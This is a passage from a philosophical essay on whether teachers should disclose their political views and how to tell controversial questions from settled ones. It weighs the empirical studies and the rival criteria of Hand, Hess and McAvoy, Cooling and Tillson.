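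Other supporters of disclosure claim that silence is itself political. In any discussion some opinions start with more support than others, and a teacher who stays silent leaves that advantage in place. Journell concludes that silence supports the status quo. After studying twelve beginning teachers committed to social justice, Deirdre Kelly and Minnes Brandes (2001) take the related position, in *Shifting Out of “Neutral”*, that teachers should draw attention to the perspectives of subordinated groups.

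This is a good reason to make sure a class hears unpopular arguments, but a weaker reason for teachers to share their own beliefs, which may be the popular ones. In a town where nearly everyone votes Democratic, a Democratic teacher who shares their views adds one more voice to the majority. That teacher could do more for debate by presenting the best Republican case, as the Beutelsbach consensus suggests when viewpoints are missing. Which groups count as subordinated, and what would help them, can also be part of what the class is debating.

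Finally, Journell compares a social studies teacher who has a political science degree to a biology teacher defending evolution, and thinks both should be free to speak as experts. The comparison fails for most of the questions that cause controversy. A biology teacher can cite evidence that settles whether species evolved. Political scientists can explain how a tax cut would affect different households, but their expertise does not settle how much inequality a country should accept.

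### What students told Hess and McAvoy

Many of these arguments depend on how students respond. The best-known evidence comes from Hess and McAvoy, who studied 1,001 American high-school students between 2005 and 2009. According to McAvoy's chapter, the study covered 35 teachers in 21 schools. The interview on GBH's site gives the figures as 21 teachers in 35 schools, probably by mistake.

Of the 518 students who answered the question, 79 per cent agreed that social studies teachers may share their opinions in class. But students sharply distinguished teachers who share their views from those who "push", "preach" or "force" them. Their teachers were evenly split on whether sharing is appropriate.

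About 77 per cent of students did not think that hearing a teacher's view would lead them to adopt it. The other 23 per cent were more likely to come from poorer families and to know little about politics. A policy that is harmless for most students may therefore still unduly influence those who have the fewest other sources of political information. 41 per cent of students suspected that their classmates would change their minds. This is consistent with the first answer, because a student only has to expect some classmates to be swayed, but people may also find it easier to see influence in others than in themselves.

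Hess and McAvoy found no evidence that classes moved towards their teachers' ideology. In what they call like-minded schools, where most people share the same politics, students and teachers largely agreed from the start, so there was little room for a shift. An average can also stay the same while individual students move in opposite directions, like the one Mr Leander drove to the right.

Withholding political views had some advantages. Students whose teachers did not share their views were significantly more likely to feel a responsibility to participate, and enjoyed having to "think more" to work out the issues for themselves. But other students said knowing the teacher's view helped them work out their own. Students in classes where the teacher mainly lectured were more in favor of teachers sharing their views than those in classes with a lot of discussion. McAvoy suggests that a provocative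 opinion makes a lecture more entertaining, while students who feel a discussion is theirs care less about what the teacher thinks.

In the first follow-up survey, 297 students agreed with their own teacher's policy on sharing political views, 12 disagreed and 23 were unsure. Students tended to approve whether or not their teacher shared, so their approval is weak evidence that either policy is right. They may have liked their teachers, or assumed that what they were used to was normal.

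These self-reports cannot show whether disclosure changes minds. Students cannot report influence they did not notice, and students in the same class often disagreed about whether their teacher was sharing views. Students can also misreport what a teacher meant. Education Week (2025), covering a survey about what teachers say in class, quotes a warning that students who remember hearing that America is fundamentally racist may have had a teacher who asked them to investigate the claim. Hess and McAvoy also did not assign teachers at random to share or withhold their views, so differences between their classes could come from other differences between the teachers.

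### Do teachers change students' politics?

A proper test of whether teachers affect students' partisanship would need students who got a politically different teacher more or less by chance. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, came close to this at a large American state university. They compared students who took the same course when instructors with different party affiliations were teaching it, and linked their transcripts to voter records from before and after college. The researchers knew of no earlier estimate of this causal effect.

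The share of students calling themselves liberal rose from 61 to 69 per cent during college, but their instructors' politics did not explain the rise. Taking about three more courses with Democratic instructors made students 0.4 percentage points less likely to be Democrats, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Baum and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than 0.46 points with 95 per cent confidence. Liberal students chose more courses with Democratic instructors, so an analysis that ignored this would make the instructors look influential. Liberal classmates did make students slightly more liberal.

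This is strong evidence against the idea that university teachers convert their students in large numbers. It does not directly measure the effect of disclosure, because the researchers knew instructors' party registration or which party's primaries they voted in, but not what they said in class. Their estimate therefore combines instructors who disclosed their views, those who steered students covertly and those who stayed silent. The students were also adults at a selective university, with average entrance-test scores at the 94th percentile nationally. In Hess and McAvoy's survey, the students who expected a teacher to sway them were younger and poorer, and knew little about politics.

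Schooling as a whole can affect political attitudes. Stelzeneder (2023), in *Does Schooling Affect Political Attitudes?*, compared Austrian apprentices who had spent ten weeks at school with others who had been working at their firms, and found that schooling raised interest in politics. Baum and colleagues also cite studies finding that nationalistic campaigns aimed at younger students changed their political views in the long run. Those effects came from lessons and official campaigns, so they are weak evidence for what happens when a teacher answers a question about a vote.

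Some researchers believe that what students hear in class matters more than whether teachers disclose their political views. A report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that young people who remembered being taught more of what it calls critical social justice ideas had different attitudes from those who remembered less. The report concludes that the teaching probably caused the attitudes, but concedes that it cannot rule out the reverse, and recommends following the same students over time.

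There is little causal evidence on how teachers' political disclosure affects school students. The available studies suggest that disclosure is unlikely to convert large numbers of students to their teachers' views, but they do not rule out an effect on a fifteen-year-old who knows little about politics. They also do not measure whether students hide their opinions to please a teacher.

### What the public will accept

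The argument from families' trust also raises the question of how adults react when teachers disclose their political views. Torres (2026), in *Americans’ Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools*, analysed 537 American adults' answers to a nationally representative survey from March 2025. A majority, 57 per cent, said that public schools should not promote specific political views. Another 16 per cent wanted schools to promote conservative views, 9 per cent wanted liberal ones, and 18 per cent did not care. Support for neutrality was almost the same among Democrats and Republicans.

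Torres then tested whether people apply this principle evenly. Each respondent read about a teacher who tells his tenth-grade government class which presidential candidate he supports. Torres randomly varied whether the teacher supported Trump, Kamala Harris, or an unnamed candidate. Respondents could call the teacher's disclosure wrong or fine, or say they lacked the information to decide.

When the teacher supported the other party's candidate, 55 per cent of Democrats and Republicans said he was wrong to tell the class, compared with 35 per cent when he supported their own party's candidate. Much of the difference arose because more people withheld judgement when the teacher was on their own side. About 38 per cent then said that they lacked information, compared with 24 per cent when he was on the other side.

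The finding calls for some caution because Torres did not preregister the analysis. Grouping people by ideology gave similar results to grouping them by party, but the effect disappeared when he grouped them by their opinion of Trump. He also points out that respondents may have imagined different consequences of disclosure. Someone who expects students to copy the teacher's views for good grades will judge the same disclosure more harshly than someone who expects students not to care.

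If the pattern holds, complaints from parents are a poor measure of whether a teacher has been unfair. A Republican teacher in a Democratic town would attract more complaints than a Democratic colleague who said just as much. Torres suggests that this uneven policing could make schools in liberal and conservative areas become more different, even though people in both say they want neutrality. It also weakens a common defence of withholding, because a school that silences only the teachers who provoke complaints avoids conflict with local families, but its students hear mostly the opinions they already know from home.

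### McAvoy's case for professional judgement

McAvoy and Hess treat disclosure as a matter of professional judgement, in which a teacher considers the classroom context, the research evidence and the aims of the lesson. Context includes the students' ages, the political make-up of the class and whether the school is public or private. The aims include teaching students to deliberate and helping them form and revise their own opinions. McAvoy does not think a single rule can settle when teachers should disclose.

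She also distinguishes sharing a view, which means presenting it as one among many, from advocating it, which means trying to convince others. She does not think advocacy is always wrong. Teachers in the study often urged students to register and vote, though Americans are free not to. But she thinks Ms Wishner's remark about Obama's economy was neither sharing nor advocacy, and was wrong because it imposed an opinion on students as if it were a fact.

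In McAvoy's third case, Mr Ford has spent two weeks on the Second Amendment with a class of high school seniors. The students have discussed the text, read majority and dissenting opinions from the Supreme Court, and compared arguments for and against restricting guns. Some have become less sure of their views. On the last day they debate whether Congress should bring back the 1994–2004 ban on making and selling assault rifles and high-capacity magazines. Halfway through, with the class evenly split and the discussion stuck, a student asks Mr Ford for his opinion.

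Mr Ford opposes the ban, but answers, "That's for you to decide." He then asks someone from each side to give the best argument for the view they disagree with. McAvoy thinks that if he had shared his view, the students would have been unlikely to adopt it just because he held it, after two weeks of work. The greater risk was that they might have stopped talking to each other and started arguing with him.

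She also describes a disclosure that could have helped. Mr Ford could have said that he leans against the ban but is troubled by a 2016 poll in which 54 per cent of Americans supported one. He could then have asked the students who agreed with him whether lawmakers should listen to the majority. This would have turned the debate to how much public opinion should count against the Bill of Rights. It would also have challenged the students on his own side, which makes it unlike an ordinary endorsement and close to soft-directive teaching. McAvoy concludes that either choice would be justified, depending on where he wants the discussion to go.

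An approach that accepts both answers still rules some things out. Mr Ford should not give his opinion on the first day, before the students have read anything, or keep repeating it until they agree. The approach also helps the government teacher with the sixteen-year-old's question. If the class has just spent two weeks comparing the candidates, the teacher could reasonably say "I voted for her" and explain which argument against her was hardest to answer. If the class has not studied the election, the teacher has a better reason to decline and start with the candidates' policies.

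The approach is weakest where it relies on teachers to observe themselves. Ms Wishner probably believes she was stating a fact, and teachers cannot decide whether to allow seepage they do not notice. Attention to context can also become an excuse for caution, because teachers who disagree with the local majority have the most to lose by speaking, even when their students would benefit most from hearing them.

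Before deciding whether to share a view, a teacher also has to decide what kind of question the class is discussing. McAvoy says that a history teacher who uses evidence to convince a student that the Holocaust happened is correcting a factual mistake, not sharing a political view. By contrast, she considers whether to ban assault rifles an open policy question. Hess and McAvoy classify political questions partly by whether people are contesting them in real public decisions, such as elections and court cases. A teacher who used another test might classify some questions differently, and would then disagree with them about which opinions there is any reason to withhold.

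## What makes a question controversial: the rival criteria

A teacher who tries to convince a class that the Holocaust happened, but lets students make up their own minds about banning assault rifles, needs a way to tell settled questions from open ones. Philosophers of education have proposed several rules for doing this, and a question that is settled under one rule can be open under another.

### Five criteria

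The simplest rule is the *behavioural criterion*, which counts a question as controversial whenever many people disagree about it. Charles Bailey, a British philosopher of education, held this view in the 1970s. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, reports that Bailey thought controversy was a "social fact" and could arise in any area of knowledge. A teacher who follows Bailey only has to judge whether people disagree, not who is right.

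Robert Dearden named this criterion and rejected it in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981). He also disagreed with people who wanted to keep controversial questions out of schools. Bertucio traces their view to logical positivism, a philosophy that accepted only logic and empirical science as sources of knowledge. A school that followed it would drop moral and political education, literature and the arts. Dearden replied that disagreement does not make a subject "an epistemological disaster area", because people can still reason about it. He proposed the epistemic criterion, under which an issue is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without either view being "contrary to reason".

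Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge, standards of truth and methods of checking that people have developed so far. Because these can change, a controversial question can become settled. People could once reasonably disagree about the far side of the moon, for example, but some of those questions are now settled. Dearden expected serious inquirers to agree on which questions were still open, but he admitted that they might not, and that it was unclear whether a vote or a panel of experts could then decide.

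Hand adopted the criterion in 2008, but he thought Dearden had conflated whether a question is controversial with whether it should be taught as controversial. Dearden had argued that children's disagreements about capital cities and spellings do not make these matters controversial. As Anders and Shudak explain in *Criteria for Controversy* (2016), Hand replied that a capital city may well be controversial among the children arguing about it, but that the important question is how a teacher should treat their dispute. Hand therefore stated the criterion as a rule about which questions to teach as controversial, and based it on the aim of making students rational.

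Tillson has since proposed a version that allows for degrees of confidence. In *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023), he argues that teachers should encourage as much confidence in a claim as the evidence supports. Students should come to think a claim probable if the evidence makes it probable, and be undecided if the evidence is evenly balanced. Teachers should present the rival views without encouraging any attitude to them only when nobody can say where the balance lies. The asteroid explanation for the dinosaurs' extinction would be open on Hand's rule if people can reasonably reject it, but Tillson would still have teachers encourage students to think it likely.

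Under the *political criterion*, which was designed for moral questions, a question is controversial when the public values of a liberal democracy, such as freedom and equality, do not entail an answer. On this view a teacher may teach that racial discrimination is wrong, because equality rules it out, but should leave open whether it is wrong to eat meat. The American philosopher John Petrovic counts himself among the criterion's defenders in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* (2016), though he describes his later position as a hybrid.

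Under Hess and McAvoy's *politically authentic criterion*, a political question is controversial when it has "traction in the public sphere", which means that it appears on ballots, in courts or legislatures, in party platforms or in political movements. The criterion has little to do with public values. *Engaging controversy in the classroom* (Jordan, 2021), a teacher's summary of Hess and McAvoy's chapter on the subject, lists immigration quotas, voter identification and the sale of raw milk as open questions in the United States. Whether women should vote and whether drunk driving should be illegal are settled questions.

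Trevor Cooling, a British scholar of religious education, objected to how Hand applied the epistemic criterion to religious beliefs. In *What is a controversial issue?* (2012), he proposed what is now known as the *diversity criterion*. By this criterion, a question is controversial when there is significant disagreement about it between communities of belief that value giving reasons and are committed to living peacefully with others. A dispute between Catholics and humanists would usually qualify, but a dispute with a violent sect would not.

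### Five questions

The table applies the wording of each criterion to five questions, leaving aside for now the exceptions that its defenders make.

| | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political | Politically authentic | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the Holocaust happen?** | Open, if enough people deny it | Settled | Open, since values cannot answer it | Settled | Settled |
| **Do vaccines cause autism?** | Open | Settled | Open, since values cannot answer it | Open where politicians contest it | Open if a qualifying community disputes it |
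| **Are humans warming the climate?** | Open | Settled | Open, since values cannot answer it | Open where a major party denies it | Open if a qualifying community disputes it |
| **Should there be a carbon tax?** | Open | Open | Open | Open where parties contest it | Open |
| **Is abortion wrong?** | Open | Open | Open | Open where its legality is in dispute | Open |

The criteria mostly give the same result for the carbon tax and abortion, but for different reasons, so their results could differ if circumstances changed. If every party in a country came to support a carbon tax and nobody campaigned against it, the tax would no longer be a live political question, but it would stay open under the epistemic criterion as long as people could reasonably disagree about how to share the cost.

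The morality of abortion is an open question under the behavioural criterion because people disagree about it. Anders and Shudak think it is also open under the epistemic criterion because people on both sides have reached their positions by reasoning. A decisive argument for one side would close the question under that criterion, even if half the public remained unpersuaded. Freedom and equality do not settle the question, because the dispute is partly about whether a foetus has a claim to them. The politically authentic criterion fits the question least well, since voters and judges decide whether abortion should be legal, and someone may think it wrong but want it to be legal.

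People who apply the same criterion can also reach different results. Anders and Shudak list same-sex marriage, along with abortion, as a question that reason leaves open. According to Petrovic, Hand thinks there are no reasonable arguments against homosexuality, so teachers should treat its moral status as settled. These views may differ partly because one concerns marriage law and the other concerns the morality of a relationship, but Hand also seems to judge the arguments differently from Anders and Shudak.

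The criteria differ most on the first three questions, which are matters of fact. On vaccines and the climate, many members of the public reject what researchers have found. In a typology described on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson calls such disputes "expert-public disagreements" and distinguishes them from disagreements among experts alone. Under the behavioural criterion, either kind can make a question controversial if enough people take part.

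### Can deniers open a settled question?

The standard objection to the behavioural criterion is that a small group can make a question controversial by denying the answer. Petrovic's example is the Holocaust, which some people deny. Bertucio cites a 2014 assignment in which Californian eighth-graders had to examine whether the Holocaust occurred or was propaganda made up for political and financial gain. The behavioural criterion would permit this assignment, and a pupil might get a good mark for a well-organised essay arguing that the Holocaust did not occur.

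Supporters of the criterion could reply that a handful of deniers is not enough to make a question controversial, since Dearden described the criterion as requiring that "numbers of people" disagree. But any threshold would be arbitrary. It would also make a question's status depend on how many people its deniers persuade, even though a false rumour about vaccines remains false however many people believe it. A high threshold would prevent a few deniers from making the Holocaust controversial, but climate science would still count as controversial in a country where a third of adults reject it.

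They could also reply that presenting a question as open does not stop students from reaching the right answer. If the evidence for the Holocaust is as strong as historians say, a fair examination of it should convince almost everyone. This might work for a well-prepared class with plenty of time. Tillson doubts that it works in general, because children often lack the background knowledge to judge complex evidence and need a source they trust to select and explain it. A neutral presentation makes them more likely to reach the wrong answer. It may also mislead them about what justifies a belief, since, as Hand argues, a teacher who is neutral whenever people disagree implies that agreement justifies beliefs, rather than evidence.

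Dearden similarly objected that the behavioural criterion would lead to "epidemic relativism", in which students come to think that truth is whatever some group believes. Hand thought that Dearden had not shown that the criterion would have this effect, or explained what would be wrong with it if it did. Hand's own argument from rationality answers the second point. The first concerns a prediction about students, which would take a study of classrooms to test.

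Anders and Shudak keep part of the behavioural criterion. They think an actual dispute is necessary to make an issue controversial, but not sufficient. Requiring a dispute still seems too strong, because some questions have no settled answer and attract no dispute. Hand, whom they quote, says such questions may be too remote from people's concerns for anyone to argue about them. For example, there may be no dispute over whether a forgotten poem was better in its first draft, but a teacher who presented an answer as fact would still be making a mistake.

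They propose their own *theoretic criterion*, under which a question is controversial if authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree on it. They add a social criterion, that the issue must matter in students' lives. The theoretic criterion gives the same results as the epistemic criterion for the three factual questions, and a teacher can apply it by checking what historians, doctors and climate scientists think. It is harder to apply to abortion, because it is unclear whether the relevant experts are philosophers, doctors, lawyers or theologians.

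### Questions that are live in politics

Hess and McAvoy reject the behavioural criterion because someone will deny almost anything. Their own criterion easily excludes fringe views that have no influence on public decisions, such as Holocaust denial, but it does not exclude a false belief that a large party supports. Jordan points out that most climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but one American party has resisted this conclusion. Jordan argues that a scientific finding is politically open if enough people to carry an election reject it, however conclusive the evidence.

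Hess and McAvoy reply by distinguishing empirical questions from policy questions. They think that a teacher who treats a settled empirical question as open is asking students to take seriously "evidence known to be false", and that teachers should rely on experts for such questions. Whether humans are warming the climate would then be settled, while whether to tax carbon would be open. In an interview with Kappan, an American education magazine, Hess defined settled issues as those where people broadly agree that a particular decision is well warranted.

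This is a sensible way to teach about climate change, but it means the politically authentic criterion no longer determines which facts are settled. Hess and McAvoy use evidence for factual questions and political traction for policy questions. Jordan adds that politicians who reject a finding often attack the experts behind it. A teacher who cites climate scientists may then seem partisan to some families, though this does not make the scientists less reliable.

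The division between facts and policy also does not help with moral questions, on which a large party may defend something that others consider plainly wrong. Joel Kushner, a teacher in Hess and McAvoy's study, asked his students whether American military intelligence should use torture in interrogations. The Bush administration and its defenders had argued that torture could prevent attacks and save innocent lives, so the question was politically live. But torture conflicts with respect for human dignity, which Hess and McAvoy regard as a core democratic value. The political criterion might therefore close this question, even though the politically authentic criterion leaves it open.

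Kushner framed the question as open but later concluded that his choice of materials had steered students against torture. Hess and McAvoy thought the steering was wrong because framing a question as open and then steering the class is manipulative, but they did not claim that his moral view was mistaken. A teacher who thinks the case against torture is decisive would do better to tell students that the question is morally settled even though politicians still argue about it.

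Hess and McAvoy's best argument for their criterion is that students must learn to take part in the politics they will actually encounter. They imagine a teacher in a state about to vote on an amendment against same-sex marriage. Telling the class there is one right answer would not prepare students for that campaign. They also think the epistemic criterion sets a much higher standard than public debate does, and would force teachers to leave out important political issues.

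Tillson replies that this confuses what teachers aim at with how they teach. A teacher who wants students to reach a particular conclusion about marriage can still let them argue about it, hear one another's reasons and look for compromises. Students can also learn to work with classmates whose views they consider immoral. The teacher might persuade mistaken students later, or only if the mistake would harm them or others.

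This reply shows that the epistemic criterion does not exclude political issues from the classroom. But the two approaches still entitle students to expect different things. Hess and McAvoy's teacher has no answer in mind for students to reach, while Tillson's may have one, and a student who discovers this after a month of apparently free discussion could reasonably feel misled. Tillson's teacher can avoid this by saying at the start that people still dispute the question but that one side has the better case.

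Some questions are also changing status. Hess and McAvoy describe them as "in the tip", moving from open to settled or back again. Same-sex marriage was moving towards settled in the United States when their book came out. Several teachers they studied already wanted to treat the question as closed and thought opposing same-sex marriage was morally equivalent to racism. Bertucio notes that, to opponents of same-sex marriage, calling the question closed was just another tactic in the dispute. The politically authentic criterion gives teachers no clear date for the change, but neither does the epistemic criterion, since arguments rarely become decisive suddenly.

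### Disagreements between communities of belief

Cooling's criterion avoids some of these problems because it counts only disputes between communities whose members value reasons and live peacefully with people who disagree with them. It suits religious education, where a class may include pupils from several such communities and a teacher who declared one of them right would be taking sides in a long-standing disagreement.

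The conditions concern how a community behaves, though, not whether its reasons are good. A peaceful religious group might reject evolution, publish long arguments against it and answer its critics politely. If the group were large enough to make the disagreement significant, the criterion would require a biology teacher to present evolution as controversial. Tillson objects that the criterion would stop schools from promoting scientific literacy in such cases. He also thinks that a commitment to peaceful coexistence is a very low standard for just relations, since a group can leave its neighbours in peace while denying that they are its equals.

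Hand replied to Cooling in 2014. According to Tillson, Hand argued that standards of this kind would distort pupils' understanding of how much confidence a given amount of evidence justifies. A pupil who had learned that evolution and creation were equally open might then expect every well-supported theory to have a respectable alternative, and would become worse at drawing sound conclusions.

Cooling replied in the same journal, in *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), that Hand had misunderstood his intention. His original article was a response to Hand's use of the epistemic criterion as the *sole* way to identify controversial issues. A more modest view is possible, on which disagreement between thoughtful communities is a sign that teachers may have judged a question too quickly. On this view, a teacher would recheck the evidence for evolution, but the class would not have to treat the theory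 as doubtful.

### Public values and private morality

Public values such as freedom and equality imply nothing about whether vaccines cause autism. Using two different terms for open and settled would not help, since the information needed is medical. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel uses case studies of conspiracy theories to argue that the behavioural and political criteria both fail in principle to distinguish open questions from settled ones. Bezalel considers the epistemic criterion necessary but not sufficient, and would add the teaching of intellectual virtues.

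Hand objects to using the political criterion on moral questions, so its defenders cannot answer him by saying that it was only ever meant for those questions and that they can use evidence for the rest. He argues that the criterion confuses teaching with law. The distinction between public and private values exists to limit what the state may force people to do, whereas moral education gives advice and information. For example, a government should not make it a crime to lie to a friend about where you spent the evening, but it does not follow that a teacher must be neutral about whether such lies are wrong.

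Hand also objects to the idea that schools should promote whatever moral outlook a society currently favours. Anders and Shudak illustrate this with divorce. Many people once thought that divorce damaged the family and that democracy depended on stable families, so divorce seemed contrary to public values. Later, people came to see it as a free choice between adults. Teachers who followed the political criterion would have taught first that divorce was wrong, then that it was controversial, and finally that it was acceptable, even if no one had found a better argument.

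This example counts more against conventional morality than against Petrovic's position. Anders and Shudak admit that Petrovic appeals to the values of a liberal democracy, and that real democratic states have often acted against those values. Someone who starts from equality can criticise popular opinion, including opinion about divorce. Disagreement over liberal principles themselves is a harder problem. Bertucio argues that liberalism is one set of assumptions among several and has no special status as the standard for what counts as reasonable.

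Defenders of the political criterion can also answer Hand's point about advice. A friend's advice is easy to ignore, but children must go to school, and the state decides what they learn there. This makes moral teaching in a state school more like the use of public power than Hand allows.

### What reasonable citizens could accept

Matthew Clayton and David Stevens develop that thought into an argument from *public reason*, the idea that a state should justify its use of power in terms all reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson sets out their reasoning before rejecting it. Citizens fund state schools through taxes, and the law governs what the schools do. A state that respects its citizens as free and equal should impose only rules they could endorse. Education policy must therefore rest on principles acceptable to reasonable people, and schools may not promote or rely on judgements that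 such people reject.

A politically "reasonable" citizen, as the term is used here, regards others as free and equal and wants society to be a fair system of cooperation. Such a person may still be wrong about history, medicine or God, so the argument is very different from the epistemic criterion, even when both lead to the same way of teaching. Clayton thinks the evidence counts against the existence of God, while Hand thinks it is indeterminate, but both want religious education to be nondirective. If Clayton adopted Hand's criterion and kept his own view of the evidence, he would have to conclude that schools should teach that God does not exist.

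The argument is attractive because it explains why being right may not be enough to justify what schools teach. An atheist government might have excellent arguments against God, but religious parents who pay for the schools would still have a complaint if those schools set out to end their children's faith. Clayton and Stevens want these parents to be able to see the schools as a shared project.

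The criterion also seems to leave too many questions open. Someone can respect others as equals and still believe that vaccines cause autism or that humans are not warming the climate. Clayton and Stevens can reply that citizens have duties to one another, including duties not to endanger children or make other countries uninhabitable. Citizens may need to know the facts about vaccines and the climate to carry out these duties, so schools can teach those facts as true. Whether to tax carbon would presumably remain an open question, as would many religious questions.

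Tillson makes three objections. The first is that nobody can tell in advance which facts citizens will need, because beliefs depend on one another. Alan Turing's work on an abstract question in logic led to modern computers, and knowledge about the climate became relevant to justice only in the last hundred years. This is a good reason for schools to teach widely and accurately, but it gives less support to teaching every truth as true against parents' objections, since some beliefs are much more likely than others to affect how people treat their neighbours.

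Tillson next argues that Clayton and Stevens's own concern for freedom counts against their position. They want people to choose their own goals, but people cannot fully do this if they are misinformed. His example comes from an Arthur C. Clarke story in which monks work to list all the names of God because they believe the universe exists for this purpose. If they were wrong, Tillson thinks they might well want to know before spending their lives on it. But the monks might also want to find out for themselves rather than be told by a government that had decided which religion was false.

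Tillson's third and most powerful objection is a dilemma. In his example, reasonable citizens disagree about whether a supplement, Z, makes medical treatment work better, and the government wants to know whether a false belief about Z would lead people to neglect their duties. To find out, it has to judge whether Z works, but then it relies on a judgement that some reasonable citizens reject, which breaks the rule that was supposed to guide it. If it refuses to judge, it must treat even dangerous falsehoods as open questions.

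A defender could respond by treating the ordinary methods of science as part of public reason. The government could then test Z without relying on any religion or ideal of the good life. Clayton and Stevens cannot easily say this, because they hold that most scientific findings, and the methods behind them, are not accepted by all reasonable people. They would have to weaken that claim. Their argument would then give the same results as the epistemic criterion on vaccines and the climate, but would still protect families from a school that tried to settle whether God exists.

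Tillson would reject this compromise in principle, since he thinks parents' objections give no weighty reason of justice to limit what children learn, but he does accept compromises in practice. Adam Laats and Harvey Siegel have proposed that American science teachers should aim for students to understand evolution and the evidence for it, without also aiming for belief. Tillson thinks a teacher should normally aim for both. Where many parents are creationists and might take their children out of public schools, however, he concedes that aiming only for understanding may often be the sensible choice.

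## The case for the epistemic criterion and its critics

Each rival criterion gives bad results in some cases, but that does not show that the epistemic criterion is right. Hand argues for it directly, from a claim about what education is for. His critics mostly accept that claim but deny that the criterion follows from it.

### Hand's two arguments

Hand thinks the central aim of education is to give students "the capacity for, and inclination to, rational thought and action". Tillson finds two separate arguments from this aim in Hand's work. He calls them the Inclusive Argument, which concerns the claims teachers must teach as true, and the Exclusive Argument, which concerns those they must not.

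The Inclusive Argument comes from Hand's 2008 article. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Education should above all make students able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. A rational person believes a claim when the evidence and arguments for it are decisive.
3. If a teacher does not endorse a claim that has decisive support, students will come to think that even decisive evidence does not oblige them to believe anything.
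4. A teacher who stays neutral on such a claim therefore makes students less rational.
5. So when the truth of such a claim is the subject of a lesson, the teacher should teach it as true.

Hand made the Exclusive Argument earlier, in *A Philosophical Objection to Faith Schools* (2003), where he re-examined the case for abolishing faith schools on the grounds that they indoctrinate. It starts from the same aim:

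1. Education should above all make students able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. A teacher has only two rational means of persuasion: presenting evidence and arguments that establish a claim, or vouching for the claim to students who see the teacher as an authority on it.
3. If nobody knows whether a claim is true, no evidence or argument establishes it.
4. Except perhaps in the earliest years of school, students know that their teachers cannot vouch for such a claim.
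5. A teacher who still gets students to believe it must have used non-rational means, such as manipulation or psychological pressure.
6. Imparting beliefs by non-rational means is indoctrination, which makes students less able to think rationally about the subject.
7. So teachers should not teach a claim as true when nobody knows whether it is.

Hand adds that a teacher who tries this and fails is still at fault, because the teaching would have indoctrinated students if it had worked.

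The epistemic criterion depends on both arguments. Many evangelical Christians believe that the earth is 6,000 years old. The Inclusive Argument is enough to show that a teacher should not promote this belief, because the evidence that the earth is older is decisive. But if the evidence does not settle whether God exists, only the Exclusive Argument gives a teacher a reason not to promote belief or disbelief in God.

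### What students learn from a teacher's silence

Warnick and Smith agree with Hand about the aim of education, but they doubt that students will draw the wrong lesson when a teacher does not endorse a well-supported claim. Tillson reports their examples of a teacher who sets a maths problem without giving the answer, or who poses a historical question for students to think about. Students correctly conclude that the teacher wants them to work it out, not that the problem has no answer or that reasons are unimportant.

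Tillson suggests Hand could reply that a maths teacher who sets a problem normally intends students to come to believe the right answer, which on Hand's definition is already directive teaching. A student who gets it wrong has to try again, perhaps with some help, and something would be amiss if the teacher never checked. But Tillson thinks a teacher could sometimes set a problem with a known answer and never plan to reveal it, without damaging anyone's rationality. Hand's argument requires this kind of silence to be harmful in itself, so Tillson sides with Warnick and Smith.

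How students interpret a teacher's silence probably depends on what they already know about the question. They know that a maths problem has an answer, even if the teacher doesn't give it. But if they have heard adults argue about whether vaccines cause autism, a teacher who presents both sides without saying which is right gives them some reason to think that doctors disagree too. The Inclusive Argument is therefore more plausible for publicly disputed questions than for maths problems.

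Like Dearden's worry about relativism, though, it depends on a prediction about students. A researcher could test the prediction by having some classes study vaccines with a teacher who draws the conclusion and others with a teacher who does not, then asking both groups what it would take to settle a scientific question.

Warnick and Smith also argue that the state of the evidence cannot by itself determine how directive a teacher should be, because learning to be rational has many dimensions. Students need to know about the subject, be able to criticise arguments, and have confidence in their own reasoning, balanced by humility. They may not gain much confidence from a teacher who never trusts them to reach a conclusion. A teacher might therefore leave a settled question open for a class that has got used to waiting to be told the answer.

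Tillson replies that teachers should trust students only as far as the students are trustworthy. Nobody would let students who consistently fail at maths run the school budget. This is fair for questions that students cannot yet evaluate, but people also become trustworthy through practice. Hand's criterion allows a class to practise on a settled question before the teacher says anything about the answer, because the criterion concerns what the teacher wants students to end up believing, not when the teacher speaks.

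Warnick and Smith also object to the encouragement that directive teachers give. They argue that students who are persuaded by the evidence do not need it, while those who are not end up believing the claim because the teacher told them to, and teachers are seldom experts whose word should carry weight. Tillson answers that teachers can inherit authority from reliable sources. He can tell you that Everest is higher than K2 without having measured either mountain, because he read it in a reliable encyclopaedia. Even physicists working with the Large Hadron Collider rely on colleagues whose specialisms they understand only dimly. A student who cannot follow the studies on vaccines relies on the biology teacher in the same way.

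Warnick and Smith think that if the teacher presents the evidence accurately, students will often recognise the stronger position without the teacher endorsing it. Tillson objects that the world's population has not converged on the best-supported views about evolution, global warming or vaccines. This suggests that making good evidence available is not enough, but it does not directly test Warnick and Smith's claim, since many of those people never had a teacher take them through the evidence carefully.

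One defence of the Inclusive Argument does not require predicting how students interpret silence. It draws on Tillson's reply to Laats and Siegel, who propose that science teachers aim only for understanding. Laats and Siegel pointed out that students can understand a theory without believing it. Even physics graduates who passed tests on the law of inertia still get questions about it wrong, and students who learn about an outdated theory usually come to disbelieve it. Tillson replies that teachers normally want this disbelief. They want students to know that the theory of the four humours is false, and they do not want them to draw blood to cure illnesses.

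Tillson then uses Siegel's own view that education should incline students to believe what good reasoning supports. Suppose a teacher tells students to believe whatever they have most reason to believe, and then shows them that they have most reason to believe in evolution. This teacher seems to be encouraging them to believe in evolution.

This reasoning fits Hand's definitions, because nondirective teaching requires an intention *not* to persuade. A teacher who wants students to follow the evidence, and knows which conclusion it supports, cannot consistently intend that they not reach it. This also explains why the maths teacher's silence about the answer is harmless, since the teacher still wants the class to find it.

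### Persuading beyond the evidence

Tillson's objection to the Exclusive Argument relies on Hand's own view that the evidence for many religious claims is ambiguous and that reasonable people interpret it differently. Someone can therefore come to believe in God on a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, without having been indoctrinated. Tillson argues that a teacher could explain such an interpretation to students, and that some of them might reasonably accept it.

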